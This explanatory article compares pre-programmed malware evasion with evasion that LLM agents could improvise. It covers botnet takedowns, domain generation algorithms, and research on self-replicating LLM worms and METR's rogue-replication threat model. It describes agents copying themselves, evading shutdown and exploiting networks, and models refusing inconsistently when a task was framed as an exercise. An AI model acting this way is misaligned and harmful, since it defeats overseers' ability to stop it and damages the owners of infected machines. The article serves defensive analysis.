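# Pre-programmed malware evasion and real-time adaptive evasion by AI agents

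## How malware is kept running when defenders act against it

Malware is software that someone puts on a computer against its owner's interests, to steal from it, spy through it or use it for other tasks. Evasion is anything that keeps malware working after defenders notice it, such as a spare server, a change of address or a rewritten file. For decades, people have planned these moves in advance and the software has carried them out. With language models that can operate computers, the running software could instead look at what defenders have just done and work out a response.

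In *pre-programmed evasion*, malware can use only the moves that people chose before they released or last updated it. In *adaptive evasion*, the running software observes what defenders did and generates a response that nobody wrote in advance. It is hard to judge how much this difference matters to defenders without knowing something about how malware is ordinarily kept running.

### Botnets, worms and command channels

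A botnet is a set of compromised machines controlled by an operator, the person or group that runs the botnet and updates its software. Most of the machines are other people's home computers, routers, cameras and TV boxes. *Recommendations for the Remediation of Bots in ISP Networks* (Livingood, Mody and O'Reirdan, 2012) lists uses for botnets, including spam, identity theft, hosting illegal content and distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops responding.

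Orders and updates reach the machines through a command channel. CyberScoop, a security news site, explains that in the usual design every machine asks a command server for orders and finds that server through a domain name stored in the malware. This makes the server the obvious weak spot. Livingood and colleagues note that some early botnets, which took their orders over a text-chat system called Internet Relay Chat, were easy to shut down once somebody had identified the server.

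A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help. A guide to handling malware from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes worms from viruses, which insert copies of themselves into other programs or files and often need a user to open one. The Code Red I worm compromised about 360,000 web servers in roughly 12 hours, and *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that a better-built scanner could have done so in under 15 minutes.

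An operator may use a worm to collect machines for a botnet, but a worm can also spread without a command channel. Without that channel, defenders can't stop the worm by cutting it off from an operator, and its author can't repair it.

### What defenders can do

The quickest countermeasure is blocking, in which a network company discards traffic to a command-and-control ("C2") server. Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers* describes a large example, in which the American carrier Lumen blocked the servers of two related botnets. FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* reports that in several cases the operators restored their infrastructure within hours.

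Patching closes the hole through which malware enters, so it protects clean machines but does nothing for those already infected. On January 2, 2026, the security firm Synthient published the flaw that the Kimwolf botnet was using to spread, giving defenders a chance to close it. The disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but several other botnets then copied its method, as Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026) reports. Many organisations also leave patches uninstalled, partly from neglect and partly because they need to test them first.

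Investigators can seize domain names and servers with a court's authority. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) describes a March 19, 2026 operation against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices. Actions like this, which cut a botnet off from its operator or remove its servers, are called takedowns.

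Defenders can also redirect infected computers to servers that the defenders control, a practice called sinkholing (Martin, 2026, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*). This cuts the operator off from the infected computers and helps defenders count them. When researchers took over one Kimwolf domain, about 2.7 million internet addresses contacted it in three days, and the researchers inferred that more than 1.8 million devices were infected.

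A machine stays infected after the malware's operator loses control of it, so someone still has to clean it. Livingood and colleagues warn that attempts at removal frequently fail, and that the only way to be sure is generally to wipe the disk and reinstall everything. Sometimes even that is not enough, and the owner has to replace hardware. After defenders sinkholed the Sality botnet in August 2026, the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation began working with internet providers to identify infections so that owners could be told, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. Occasionally defenders can clean machines remotely. TechRadar's *FBI takes down Russian malware network used to attack NATO allies* describes a tool the FBI built to send the Snake espionage malware a command to overwrite its own vital components.

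Finally, police can arrest the operator, which removes the person who would have written the next update. Canadian and German authorities targeted the people behind the four botnets at the same time as the March seizures.

The effects of takedowns often fade. *Marked for Disruption*, a study of malware delivery networks, cites earlier research in which most takedowns had minimal effect after six weeks. *Master of Puppets* (2015), an analysis of control software that investigators obtained from the Cutwail spam botnet, offers a reason: criminals can react to each countermeasure and make their botnets harder to take down. This explanation does not specify who works out the reaction or when they do so.

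### Three moments at which a move can be decided

A malware developer can decide in advance how the program will respond when defenders act. MITRE ATT&CK's *Fallback Channels* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists dozens of programs built this way. DustySky contains two domain names and tries the second if the first does not respond. TAINTEDSCRIBE picks at random from five addresses and, when one fails, waits 60 seconds before trying another. JHUHUGIT tries to reach its server directly, then through a proxy, then from inside a running browser. After three days without contact from the attacker, Ebury starts computing domain names by a rule known as a domain generation algorithm.

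The evasion in these programs is pre-programmed because a person with the complete code could set out every branch before the program takes any of them. This is true even of the programs that check their circumstances and choose between options, including one that in effect chooses at random. Five hundred spare addresses are harder for defenders to deal with than five, and a rule that generates new names every day is harder still, but an analyst who has taken the program apart has the same list or rule that the program uses.

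The second opportunity comes after release, when the operator has seen what defenders did and sends an update. This practice is old. Weaver and colleagues described worms that checked websites or newsgroups for new code. In the recent case of Kimwolf, unknown parties took down its command domains at least three times, according to XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed*, and its operators responded by moving to the Ethereum Name Service, a blockchain directory whose records domain registrars cannot control. On February 3, 2026, the security company Palo Alto Networks found a version with a further backup on the anonymity network Tor, which the developers had added in direct response to takedowns in December 2025. The new code therefore took them weeks at most, compared with hours to replace a server.

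Kimwolf's developers again shipped a fixed set of responses. They hard-coded the Tor backup and the five public access points through which the malware looked up its Ethereum names. The update made Kimwolf harder to cut off, but the software on each device was no better than before at responding to countermeasures the developers had not foreseen.

Operators also need a channel to deliver updates, and takedowns target that channel. After some of the blocks on Aisuru and Kimwolf, traffic to the servers that hosted their malware spiked. FastNetMon interprets this as the operators rushing new software to devices they were about to lose. Defenders also took those servers offline.

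Sality's operator had given up the option of upgrading the botnet. The malware spread by attaching itself to program files, so a new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) reports that the machines still communicated as they had 20 years earlier, which made every weakness in the protocol permanent. The botnet nonetheless lasted more than two decades using methods its author had chosen at the start.

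The third moment when a response to defenders could be chosen is while the malware runs unattended, with no person or prepared list to supply one. Conventional malware has no general way of choosing a response then, but a language model working as an agent might.

### The loop of an AI agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions, receives their results and uses them to choose what to do next. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) contrasts agents with workflows, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of calls to the model in advance. Malware that calls a model at one fixed point, say to reword part of its own code, is a workflow, because the programmer has still chosen the steps it takes.

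The agent works in a loop. The model receives a description of its situation, such as an error message, reasons about what it implies, and selects an action. Software around the model carries out the action and adds the result to the text, which the model then uses to decide again. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a working version that also checks the text's length every round and condenses it if it is too long. The loop stops when the model gives a final answer instead of selecting another action.

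That surrounding software is the harness. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) adopts the formula "Agent = Model + Harness". Much of what an agent can do depends on the harness, which runs the commands, stores the notes and determines what the model sees. A model's parameters do not change during use, and it retains nothing between conversations, so an agent can account for a server blocked yesterday only if its harness saved a record of the block and included it in the model's input. If the harness gives the agent no view of the network, the agent cannot detect that the server is no longer available.

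Harnesses are mostly ordinary software that people wrote beforehand, so even a thoroughly adaptive agent has a pre-programmed part that defenders can look for and study.

The model's developers also set its parameters before anyone used it, but its behaviour is less pre-programmed than a list of addresses because nobody wrote its replies into the file and nobody can read them off it. Models also choose their words partly at random, so the same situation can lead to different actions. A defender with a copy could run the model many times on a similar problem and learn what it tends to do. This would be very useful, but it would still give the defender only a sample of the possible moves, whereas the analyst of DustySky has all of them.

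### One blocked server, three ways

In a hypothetical botnet, home cameras get their orders from a single server. The internet provider that serves all the cameras then starts discarding traffic to that server.

Suppose the malware's author prepared for this with four spare addresses. Each camera fails to connect, waits a minute and reconnects through the next address. The provider's analysts take apart a copy of the malware, find all four spares and block them on Tuesday. The cameras keep cycling through the blocked addresses because the program has no other instructions for regaining contact.

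An attentive operator can help the botnet survive by responding to what defenders do. If she sees the cameras switch to a spare address and guesses why, she can rent a new server and send out its address while the spare still works. The analysts then have to start again with a new sample. But if the provider blocks all five addresses at once, she has no way to send the cameras new instructions. If the police arrest her, the botnet can again rely only on its list of addresses.

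In the last version, all five addresses are blocked, the operator is asleep, and an agent is running on a computer in one of the homes. When its connection fails, the agent checks whether other sites respond. They do, so it infers that the problem is with the server or the path to it, not the home connection. It then tries another way to send a message and reads the result. If the attempt fails, the failure is added to the text the agent uses in the next round. The agent does all this without human help, and an analyst reading the code the day before could not have found this sequence of steps in it.

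Even this favorable account has two problems. First, a spare address works because the operator and the malware both already have it, but a new route devised by the agent is useless until someone at the other end knows to look there. Second, the model needs hardware to run on. A camera's hardware is far too limited for a capable model, and an agent that reaches its model over the internet adds another connection that defenders can block.

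### Four abilities that "adapting" can mean

People who say that an AI agent could adapt to defenders may mean any of four abilities. The agent might restore contact with its operator after a block, seizure or sinkhole cuts it off. It might change its code so that security software trained on earlier copies no longer recognises it. It might replace the machines that defenders clean by finding a way into computers its author never planned for. Or it might stay unnoticed, which delays all the countermeasures.

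Malware can have some of these abilities without the others. Sality altered its code from copy to copy and kept infecting machines without effort from its operator, but it could not change the protocol through which defenders eventually isolated it.

The abilities can also interfere with each other. Weaver and colleagues point out that devices can detect scanning for new victims effectively because it is highly abnormal behaviour for most machines. MITRE ATT&CK recommends that defenders watch for unusual outbound connections just after a command channel goes down, and a machine searching for a new route makes such connections. An agent that tries twenty routes in an evening may regain contact but also expose the computer it runs on. A demonstration of one ability is therefore weak evidence for the other three, so each is examined separately below.

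## Two views of what adaptation by AI agents would change

Security researchers draw different conclusions from much the same evidence about AI agents. Some think malware that can work out its own responses would be a new kind of threat, because measures that used to end an outbreak would only interrupt it. Others think agents speed up a contest that defenders already know how to fight. The two groups disagree partly about facts that nobody has established and partly about what to compare an agent with.

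### The case for a change in kind

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm driven by a language model, which a team led by University of Toronto researchers built and released on a simulated company network. The paper contrasts such worms with traditional ones, which run on "encoded logic", attack steps written in advance that fail when a target differs from what the worm's writers assumed. An AI-driven worm can run on "generated logic", in which the model examines a target, devises an attack for it and revises the attack if it fails.

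With some help from other researchers' work, the argument runs as follows:

1. Takedowns and patches worked in the past because something in the malware was fixed, such as the flaws it could exploit or the servers it could contact.
2. An agent can generate a new move after it has observed the countermeasure.
3. Defenders therefore cannot get a complete list of its moves by taking the software apart, and closing one route leaves others open.
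4. An agent that needs no instructions needs no operator, so an arrest does not stop it.
5. If the agent runs an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on stolen hardware, no AI company can stop it by refusing service.
6. Once the agent has copied itself widely, no single machine is essential to it.

If all of this is true, a patch, a seizure or an arrest could no longer end an outbreak. Defenders would have to find every copy of the agent or secure every machine it could enter.

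The claim about fixed parts fits the history of worms well. In 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days, using a flaw for which a patch had existed for months. Guan and colleagues argue that patching has been enough to interrupt such worms because each one carries a finite set of exploits. The claim fits botnets less well, because their operators can change the software. Kimwolf could no more adapt on its own than WannaCry could, but its operators kept changing it, and botnets have often recovered within weeks of a takedown.

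A conventional worm could carry hundreds of exploits and try each in turn, but its logic would still be written in advance. As Guan and colleagues point out, it could not reinterpret an ambiguous clue or build a new attack from several observations. This limitation matters most for weak passwords, badly set permissions and similar mistakes, which look different on every machine and have no single patch. An agent can also gain new attacks after release. The Toronto worm read public advisories and exploited three flaws disclosed after its model's training had ended.

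All of this concerns breaking into machines, and extending it to evading defenders is an inference. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of concealment, and they suggest that a future attacker could use the same reasoning to clean logs, imitate normal traffic or open hidden channels. That is plausible, but a model that is good at finding ways into machines may still be poor at predicting what a defender will notice.

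The Toronto worm also contained a good deal of encoded logic. Its harness moved the model through eight fixed phases, limited the number of steps in each and forced it to give up on failing ideas. The model made so many errors when copying the worm to new machines that the researchers wrote tools for that step, leaving the model to handle the cases where the tools failed. An analyst who captured a copy would find the phases, the tools and the library of guidance, and could look for the traces they leave, although the copy would not contain the attack the worm was going to use on a particular machine.

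#### No operator, no vendor and no off switch

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment by Palisade Research, describes two ways a self-copying agent might get loose. A person could release it deliberately, or it could start copying itself on its own initiative. Arresting the person who released it would not affect the copies already running, and if the agent acted on its own, there may be no criminal to arrest. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) calls this a blind spot, because traditional defence planning is concerned with human adversaries.

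However, an ordinary worm can already spread without an operator, and Sality continued for years without upgrades. Until now, malware has either needed a person to respond to unforeseen countermeasures or been stuck with its original plan, and defenders could attack whichever weakness they faced. An agent that adapted without supervision would be new because it would have neither weakness. This is the best reason for thinking that the change would be one of kind rather than degree.

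Guan and colleagues ran their worm on a downloaded model without any commercial service, and call AI companies' controls "structurally irrelevant" to stopping it. The model's safety training is little help either. Air and colleagues note that anyone with the model's files can remove it by further training, and in their tests the models refused inconsistently, sometimes complying when the researchers described the task as an exercise.

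Air and colleagues also warn that there would be "no single off switch" for a spreading population of agents. In the Toronto design, surviving copies could take over the work of lost ones and reinfect cleaned machines. Copies may also be hard to recognise. Palisade's copies reached new machines by several methods and ended up with different settings. The researchers built some of this variety into the experiment, but in some runs the agent downloaded the model from a public site, without being prompted to, instead of copying it from the first machine. Every copy still had to transfer a very large file, about 119 gigabytes for the biggest model, and then run the model on a powerful processor. A defender could watch for large transfers and heavy processor use without knowing which method the agent would choose, although both are routine in companies that run AI.

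*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also argues that AI agents will evolve, as copies that are better at evading detection displace the others. This requires copies to differ in ways that they pass on. Copies of one model file start with identical parameters, so inherited differences would have to come from the notes, instructions or code around the model, unless the agents could also retrain it. The Toronto worm occasionally rewrote its own code, so such differences could arise, but none of these experiments has shown a population of agents improving in this way.

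### METR's rogue replication model

The worry about AI systems that resist shutdown predates both experiments. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, had an early threat model called Autonomous Replication and Adaptation. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) groups it with similar threat models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All of them cover abilities including acquiring resources, self-replication and self-improvement.

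In 2024 METR introduced the rogue replication threat model. Air and colleagues say it treated autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes rogue replication more fully. One or more agents learn to copy themselves, secure computing power and avoid shutdown, and the resulting population outlives its original task. Nobody has authority over all the systems involved, so nobody can enforce a shutdown across them. Botnets pose a milder version of this problem, since their machines also belong to many owners in many countries. Governments have sometimes acted together against botnets, but they did so by targeting servers and people that an independent agent might not need.

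AI companies later gave replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic first made it a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026, while OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay releases. These changes are weak evidence that AI models cannot achieve replication. Over roughly the same period, the UK AI Security Institute measured a rise in success on replication tasks from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though it reported no model attempting to replicate spontaneously.

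METR later reported in its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, that the agents AI companies used internally could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without any person knowing or approving, and may have had a motive to do so. It also found that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or made one robust to a high-priority effort to shut it down. Adaptive evasion depends on stealth, strategic judgment and modelling adversaries, and METR found agents notably weaker at these than at engineering.

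METR's finding supports the more sceptical view for early 2026, with two qualifications. The agents would have been hiding on machines belonging to the company that was hunting them, whereas the owner of an infected home computer has no comparable security team. But an attacker using a downloaded model would have had a less capable agent than the internal ones METR studied. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so its finding gives no reason to expect a lasting limit.

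### The case for a faster version of a familiar contest

Many people who respond to real intrusions see more continuity. Their case also has six parts:

1. Botnets have long adapted to defenders, because human operators watch what happens and send updates.
2. Agents mostly exploit known weaknesses, so the usual precautions still keep them out.
3. Agents leave traces that defenders can learn to recognise.
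4. Real networks are less uniform, and better defended, than the laboratories in which agents have succeeded.
5. Defenders can use agents as well, so both sides get faster.
6. An agent that needs a large model depends on scarce hardware or on a company's service, and defenders can attack that dependence.

In this view, attackers will act more often and more quickly, but the same defensive measures will keep working for the same reasons. Defenders who are slow or careless will lose more than before.

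Google's threat analysts are the most important source for the second and third points. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports their November judgment that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same" and that attackers still get in through stolen passwords and unpatched systems. The analysts see speed and scale as the new challenge. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues". The analysts also found that the agent tools criminals now use "trade stealth for velocity" and leave recognisable traffic and code.

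Security managers reacted to the Toronto worm in a similar way. In TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, Trevor Horwitz of the security company TrustNet describes AI worms as a development of problems his profession already understands, such as automated malware and poorly segmented networks. He expects attackers to use AI for parts of an attack before anyone releases a worm like Toronto's. Mike Wilkes of Aikido Security recommends "all the boring controls", including removing default passwords, and advises against buying products advertised as protection from AI malware. Both men work for security vendors, but Wilkes's advice against buying these products hardly serves the industry's interest. Both are offering professional judgment, and neither cites a test in which those controls stopped an adaptive worm.

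#### How well the parts hold up

There is solid evidence that people adapt malware in response to defenders, including malware that uses an AI model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes PROMPTSPY, an Android program that asks Google's Gemini model how to operate the phone's screen. When defenders block its servers, its operators can use the command channel to supply new servers and new keys for the model. This group used AI to operate the screen and left the response to defenders to people, but other groups may divide the work differently.

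Horwitz's remark that real networks are "messy" contains two arguments, one much better than the other. The better one is that real networks have security software and staff who react. The Toronto network had no active defences, at least one exploitable flaw on every machine, and no internal barriers, which leaves a serious gap in the evidence. The weaker argument is that real networks have inconsistent settings and old equipment. These hinder encoded logic, which depends on the target being as the author expected, but generated logic is meant to cope with variety. Wilkes makes almost the opposite point, that large companies' exceptions and forgotten devices are just where a worm like this would find openings.

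Defenders are automating. According to Google figures reported in TechRadar's *An AI-led defense strategy that's overseen by humans*, an agent that examines security alerts handled more than five million in a year and cut a typical analysis from 30 minutes to 60 seconds. But faster analysis helps only if someone acts on the result. A company may still need days to test a patch, and nobody monitors the alerts from most infected cameras and TV boxes. Automation is therefore most useful to the organisations that were already best defended.

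An AI agent's dependence on a model is a weakness, but how serious a weakness is uncertain. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) cites Google's finding that the cost of models and computing power is one of the main barriers for attackers, and in one case stolen access to a model lasted only about 24 hours before it was revoked. Attackers can avoid the vendor by running a downloaded model, but they need machines that can run it. Air and colleagues think that finding such machines that are also reachable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle to self-replication outside the laboratory. A counterargument is that this obstacle is shrinking as capable models get smaller and powerful processors become more common.

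The case for continuity should not rest on agents' lack of independence, because Google's assessments of that independence have changed quickly. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced a new phase in which malware changed its behaviour while running. In the February 2026 edition, the group had still seen no "breakthrough capabilities" among state-backed hackers. In September it had not observed attackers using fully autonomous pipelines, but in November it reported automated discovery and exploitation of flaws with no human involved. By then it expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*.

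Google's announcement of the November findings, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, says that people working at human speed cannot defend against machine-speed threats. The announcement is also an advertisement for Google's defensive products. Still, the analysts' position is coherent, because they think attackers' methods have changed little but attacks have sped up enough to make purely human defence unworkable.

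### What the two sides share

Both sides accept that agents can adjust their tactics in response to what they find. Google's analysts list this among the ordinary features of the attack tools they see. Both sides also agree that most successful attacks use known flaws and common mistakes. Hultquist takes this to mean that attackers have invented little. Guan and colleagues cite the same fact to explain why a small, free model is dangerous even if it discovers nothing new.

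The two camps also give similar practical advice for the near term. Guan and colleagues recommend quicker patching, constant checks on who may access what, and networks divided so that one compromised machine can reach few others. In a public summary of their work, they write that dividing a network even in basic ways would substantially limit their worm. They also agree with Google that current agents are conspicuous and that later ones may not be.

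Much of the remaining dispute comes from the choice of comparison. People who see a change in kind usually compare an agent with an unattended worm, which can't respond to anything its author failed to foresee. People who see continuity compare it with a skilled criminal, who can adapt during an attack. Whether agents are faster also depends on the comparison. They are faster than human intruders, but the Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. Code Red, which used one fixed method, spread far more widely in about half a day.

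A large enough difference in speed can also have the effect of a difference in kind. Suppose defenders take *D* days to find and block each route a botnet uses, and attackers take *A* days to open the next one. The botnet is in contact with its operator for a share *D*/(*A* + *D*) of the time. If *D* is 10 and *A* is 14, the share is about 42%. If an agent cuts *A* to one hour, the share rises above 99%, and if defenders also cut *D* to one hour, it falls to 50%. For pre-programmed malware that has used up its list of routes and lost its operator, *A* is infinite and the share is zero.

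These numbers are only illustrative, and they leave out defenders cleaning machines and attackers infecting more. The first few results need only a change in speed, which both sides expect, but keeping *A* finite with no operator requires an agent that can always find another route, which is the main point the two sides disagree on.

### Findings that would decide between them

Five questions of fact do most of the work in this disagreement.

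Defenders who have the rule by which malware generates domain names can work out tomorrow's names today. If they have beaten botnets mainly by predicting their moves this way, they would lose their best tool against an agent with no such rule, which supports the view that adaptation is a change in kind. The case for continuity is stronger if prediction has mattered less than control over servers and domain registries, or if some fixed plans already produce more moves than anyone can block. It would be stronger still if agents turned out to need a meeting place agreed with their operators in advance, because defenders could look for it.

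If people did nearly all the adapting in past botnets, agents would be taking over an existing job, as the case for continuity says. But if those botnets also faded once their operators were gone, an agent that replaced the operators would remove the defenders' most reliable way of winning. Botnets that lost their operators are therefore the most useful evidence. Rapid decline afterwards would suggest that adaptation without human operators helps an attacker a great deal, while long survival on the original programming would suggest that it adds less than it seems to.

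Malware has disguised itself by rewriting its code for decades, so an AI agent that produced a different-looking file would prove little. A change in kind would be more likely if agents could repeatedly defeat detectors that defenders had updated to catch their earlier versions, without breaking the malware. For spreading to new machines, the important result would be an agent that kept finding ways through a well-maintained network where few computers had flaws. If agents succeed only where someone has left a known flaw unfixed, defenders can still stop them with ordinary maintenance, although they will have to fix many flaws instead of one.

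**What does an agent need in order to run?** If an agent could adapt well using a small model on ordinary office or home computers, it would have millions of possible hosts and little need of a vendor. That would support the claim that nobody could turn it off. If good adaptation requires the largest models, attackers must either use them through companies that can revoke access or find rare and closely watched hardware. A small model may be able to exploit a known flaw but not plan around a defender, so success on a test of the first ability should not count as evidence of the second.

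**Can agents survive against defenders who respond?** Neither the Toronto worm nor Palisade's agents faced anyone trying to stop them. If an agent survived for weeks while competent defenders blocked its connections, cleaned infected machines and searched for it, that would be strong evidence for a change in kind, especially if the agent had no human help. If its attempts to regain contact led defenders to it, that would be evidence against such a change. To test whether adaptation was the reason an agent survived, researchers would need to run a second piece of malware against the same defenders, with the same starting access and a fixed plan written by a skilled author. If that malware lasted as long as the agent, the agent's ability to improvise would not have helped it survive longer.

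## Domain generation and fast-flux

The first of the four abilities is restoring contact after defenders cut it, and malware authors have two old techniques for this. A domain generation algorithm (DGA) gives infected machines a long, changing list of domain names to try, while fast-flux keeps one name and rotates the addresses behind it. Defenders can learn either plan by reverse-engineering the malware, but how much that helps depends on whether they can act on it. In the best-documented case, they could compute every name ahead of time, but nearly a million machines still evaded them.

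### How a domain generation algorithm works

The domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, translates a domain name such as example.com into a server's numerical address. Anyone can register an unused name for a few dollars a year. The ending, such as .com, is called the top-level domain. Each top-level domain has a registry, an organisation that keeps the list of names under it.

A DGA uses this system to arrange a meeting:

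1. The author puts a rule in the malware and keeps a copy. The rule needs a seed, which is a set of starting values, usually a fixed number and the date.
2. Each infected machine feeds the seed into the rule and gets a list of mostly meaningless names. All the machines can compute the same list without communicating.
3. The operator runs the same rule, registers one name from the list and points it at a new server.
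4. The machines work through the list. Most lookups fail because nobody owns the names, but eventually a machine reaches the operator's server and receives its orders.

If defenders seize that name, the operator registers another.

Defenders who capture a copy of the malware can predict the domain names by running the same rule with next month's dates. They can then register the names first, ask registries to withhold them, or direct them to a sinkhole. They can also search a network's DNS records for the names, since a computer that looks one up is probably infected.

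### Conficker

Conficker was a Windows worm that appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of computers. Its first two versions each computed 250 domain names a day. *Conficker C Analysis* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) reports that infected machines went through the whole list every two or three hours. The operator therefore needed only one live domain to reach every infected machine that was online, while defenders had to take control of all 250.

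A similar defense had recently failed against Srizbi, a spam botnet. In November 2008 the security company FireEye registered domain names before the botnet's operators could, which kept them out for about two weeks. FireEye then could no longer afford the registrations, and the operators regained control. With Conficker, the firm Support Intelligence began by registering 500 names a day at its own expense, according to Piscitello's *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010). CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009) puts the cost at thousands of dollars a day for the foreseeable future.

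To solve the money problem, the defenders went to the organisations that control domain names. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, waived its fees, and most of the companies handling the registrations charged nothing. These organisations formed the Conficker Working Group with Microsoft, security firms and academics. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history based on interviews with 15 members, reports that when the group went public on February 12, 2009, it had already registered every Conficker name for the next ten days.

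Conficker's author responded quickly. Four days after the announcement, defenders found a version that could receive updates without using a domain name. By early March some machines were running a major rewrite, Conficker C, which would compute 50,000 names a day across 110 top-level domains. On March 10 and 17, the group mistakenly left two of the older versions' names unregistered, which let more machines upgrade. Nearly a million machines moved to the new version in total. The group had probably handled about 20,000 names by then, so an error rate of roughly one in 10,000 was enough for the author to update more machines.

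The pre-programmed plan did give defenders some warning. Conficker C was coded to start using the longer list on April 1. Porras and his colleagues published their first analysis on March 8, which left more than three weeks to contact over 100 registries. The Rendon Group reports that defenders blocked all the names on April 1 and that nothing happened.

A week later the author bypassed the block by using Conficker C's ability to pass updates directly between infected machines, and installed a spam program and fake antivirus software. The Rendon Group found no further updates after that. Members of the Conficker Working Group considered keeping the author from controlling the botnet their main success, but they had failed to clean the infected machines, which they saw as their main failure. A year after the worm appeared, between five and thirteen million computers still had one of the early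 versions, so the working group had to keep blocking domain names.

### What 50,000 names a day cost each side

Each machine running Conficker C picked 500 of the day's 50,000 names at random and tried each of them once. A single live name therefore had a 500/50,000, or 1%, chance of being among those a given machine tried. If the operator keeps *m* names live for a day, the share of machines reached is approximately

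1 − 0.99^*m*

With 100 live names, this is about 63%. With one new name a day, the chance that a machine has reached none of them after *n* days is 0.99^*n*, which falls to one half after about 69 days. Symantec's *W32.Downadup.C Pseudo-Random Domain Name Generation* (2009) estimates that one name a day would reach a third of the botnet in a month. The formula gives 26%, so the estimate is slightly too high, because some machines would be reached twice.

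The operator needs about 69 names to reach half the machines, whether all on one day or spread over ten weeks. Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues (2009), in *Your Botnet is My Botnet*, price each name at $5 to $10, so the operator would pay $345 to $690. They calculate that buying all of Conficker's names would cost defenders $91.3 million to $182.5 million a year.

Defenders paid no registration fees because registries could withhold the names. They did have to commit staff time, coordinate many organisations, and check for names that already belonged to somebody else. The worm's list for March 13 included a domain owned by Southwest Airlines, and traffic from millions of infected machines might have overwhelmed the airline's website.

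The longer list also slowed the operator's access to the machines. One domain name had previously reached all of them within hours, but now reached only 1% in a day. Symantec suggests the author may have wanted this, because few servers could handle three million machines connecting at once.

The formula also shows that defenders had little room for error. Conficker C chose among 116 endings at random, so a single ending left open would have given the operator about 431 usable names a day, enough to reach almost 99% of machines. A few registries said that blocking the names as requested would break their countries' rules, and Piscitello reports that some would not act without a court order, which is hard to reconcile with a complete block on April 1. Even if the block was complete that day, Conficker's author had little reason to test it if another channel was available, and the Rendon Group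 remarks that the author did not seem to have tried very hard. The quiet day is therefore weak evidence that defenders could have held off a determined operator.

Piscitello concludes that blocking names in advance "does not scale", because a malware author can lengthen the list of domains with a small code change, while every extra registry involved adds work and another chance of error. Defenders therefore face a serious problem even when they can predict every domain the malware will generate.

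### The Torpig takeover

Torpig, malware that stole passwords and bank details, generated far fewer domain names than Conficker. Each infected machine computed one name for the week and tried it with the endings .com, .net and .biz. If all three failed, it computed a name for the day and tried the same endings. If those failed too, it tried a few fixed names in its configuration file.

Stone-Gross and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, worked out Torpig's rule for generating domain names and noticed that the operators rarely registered names far ahead. They bought the .com and .net names for the three weeks starting on January 25, 2009, and set up a server that gave the replies the infected machines were programmed to accept. The criminals already owned the .biz names, but the machines would try those only if the first two failed. When a complaint got the researchers'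 .com name suspended on January 31, the machines switched to the .net name and so stayed connected to the researchers' server.

The researchers held the botnet for ten days and collected almost 70 gigabytes of data. They counted about 182,800 infected machines, but these contacted the server from more than 1.2 million internet addresses because many providers regularly give customers new ones. Counting addresses can therefore exaggerate a botnet's size several times over. *Analysis of a Botnet Takeover* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2011) reports that the stolen data included the login details of 8,310 accounts at 410 financial institutions.

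The takeover ended on February 4, when the operators distributed a version of Torpig with a new rule for generating domains. They could still update the infected machines because Mebroot, the separate program that had installed Torpig, had its own channel to the operators. Stone-Gross and colleagues could not explain why the operators had waited so long.

Torpig and Conficker differed in what defenders could do after taking over a domain name. Torpig accepted any server that replied in the right format, so the researchers could have sent it new settings, but they chose not to for fear of disrupting something like a hospital computer. Conficker installed only software digitally signed with a secret key. Its author kept that key, and the malware contained only what it needed to check signatures. A captured copy could therefore give defenders the rule for generating domain names, which let them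 cut the author off and count the infected machines, but not the key they needed to give the machines orders.

### Seeds that nobody knows in advance

Unpredictable seeds would deprive defenders of advance warning, but few malware authors have used them. In *DGArchive*, Plohmann (2015) compared 40 malware families that used DGAs and found unpredictable seeds in only two, Torpig and the Bedep botnet. (The Santa Barbara researchers exploited a fully predictable rule in Torpig, so he must be referring to another version.) Sixteen of the 40 families did not use the date, so their domain lists never changed. Twenty-eight had no other working way to find their servers.

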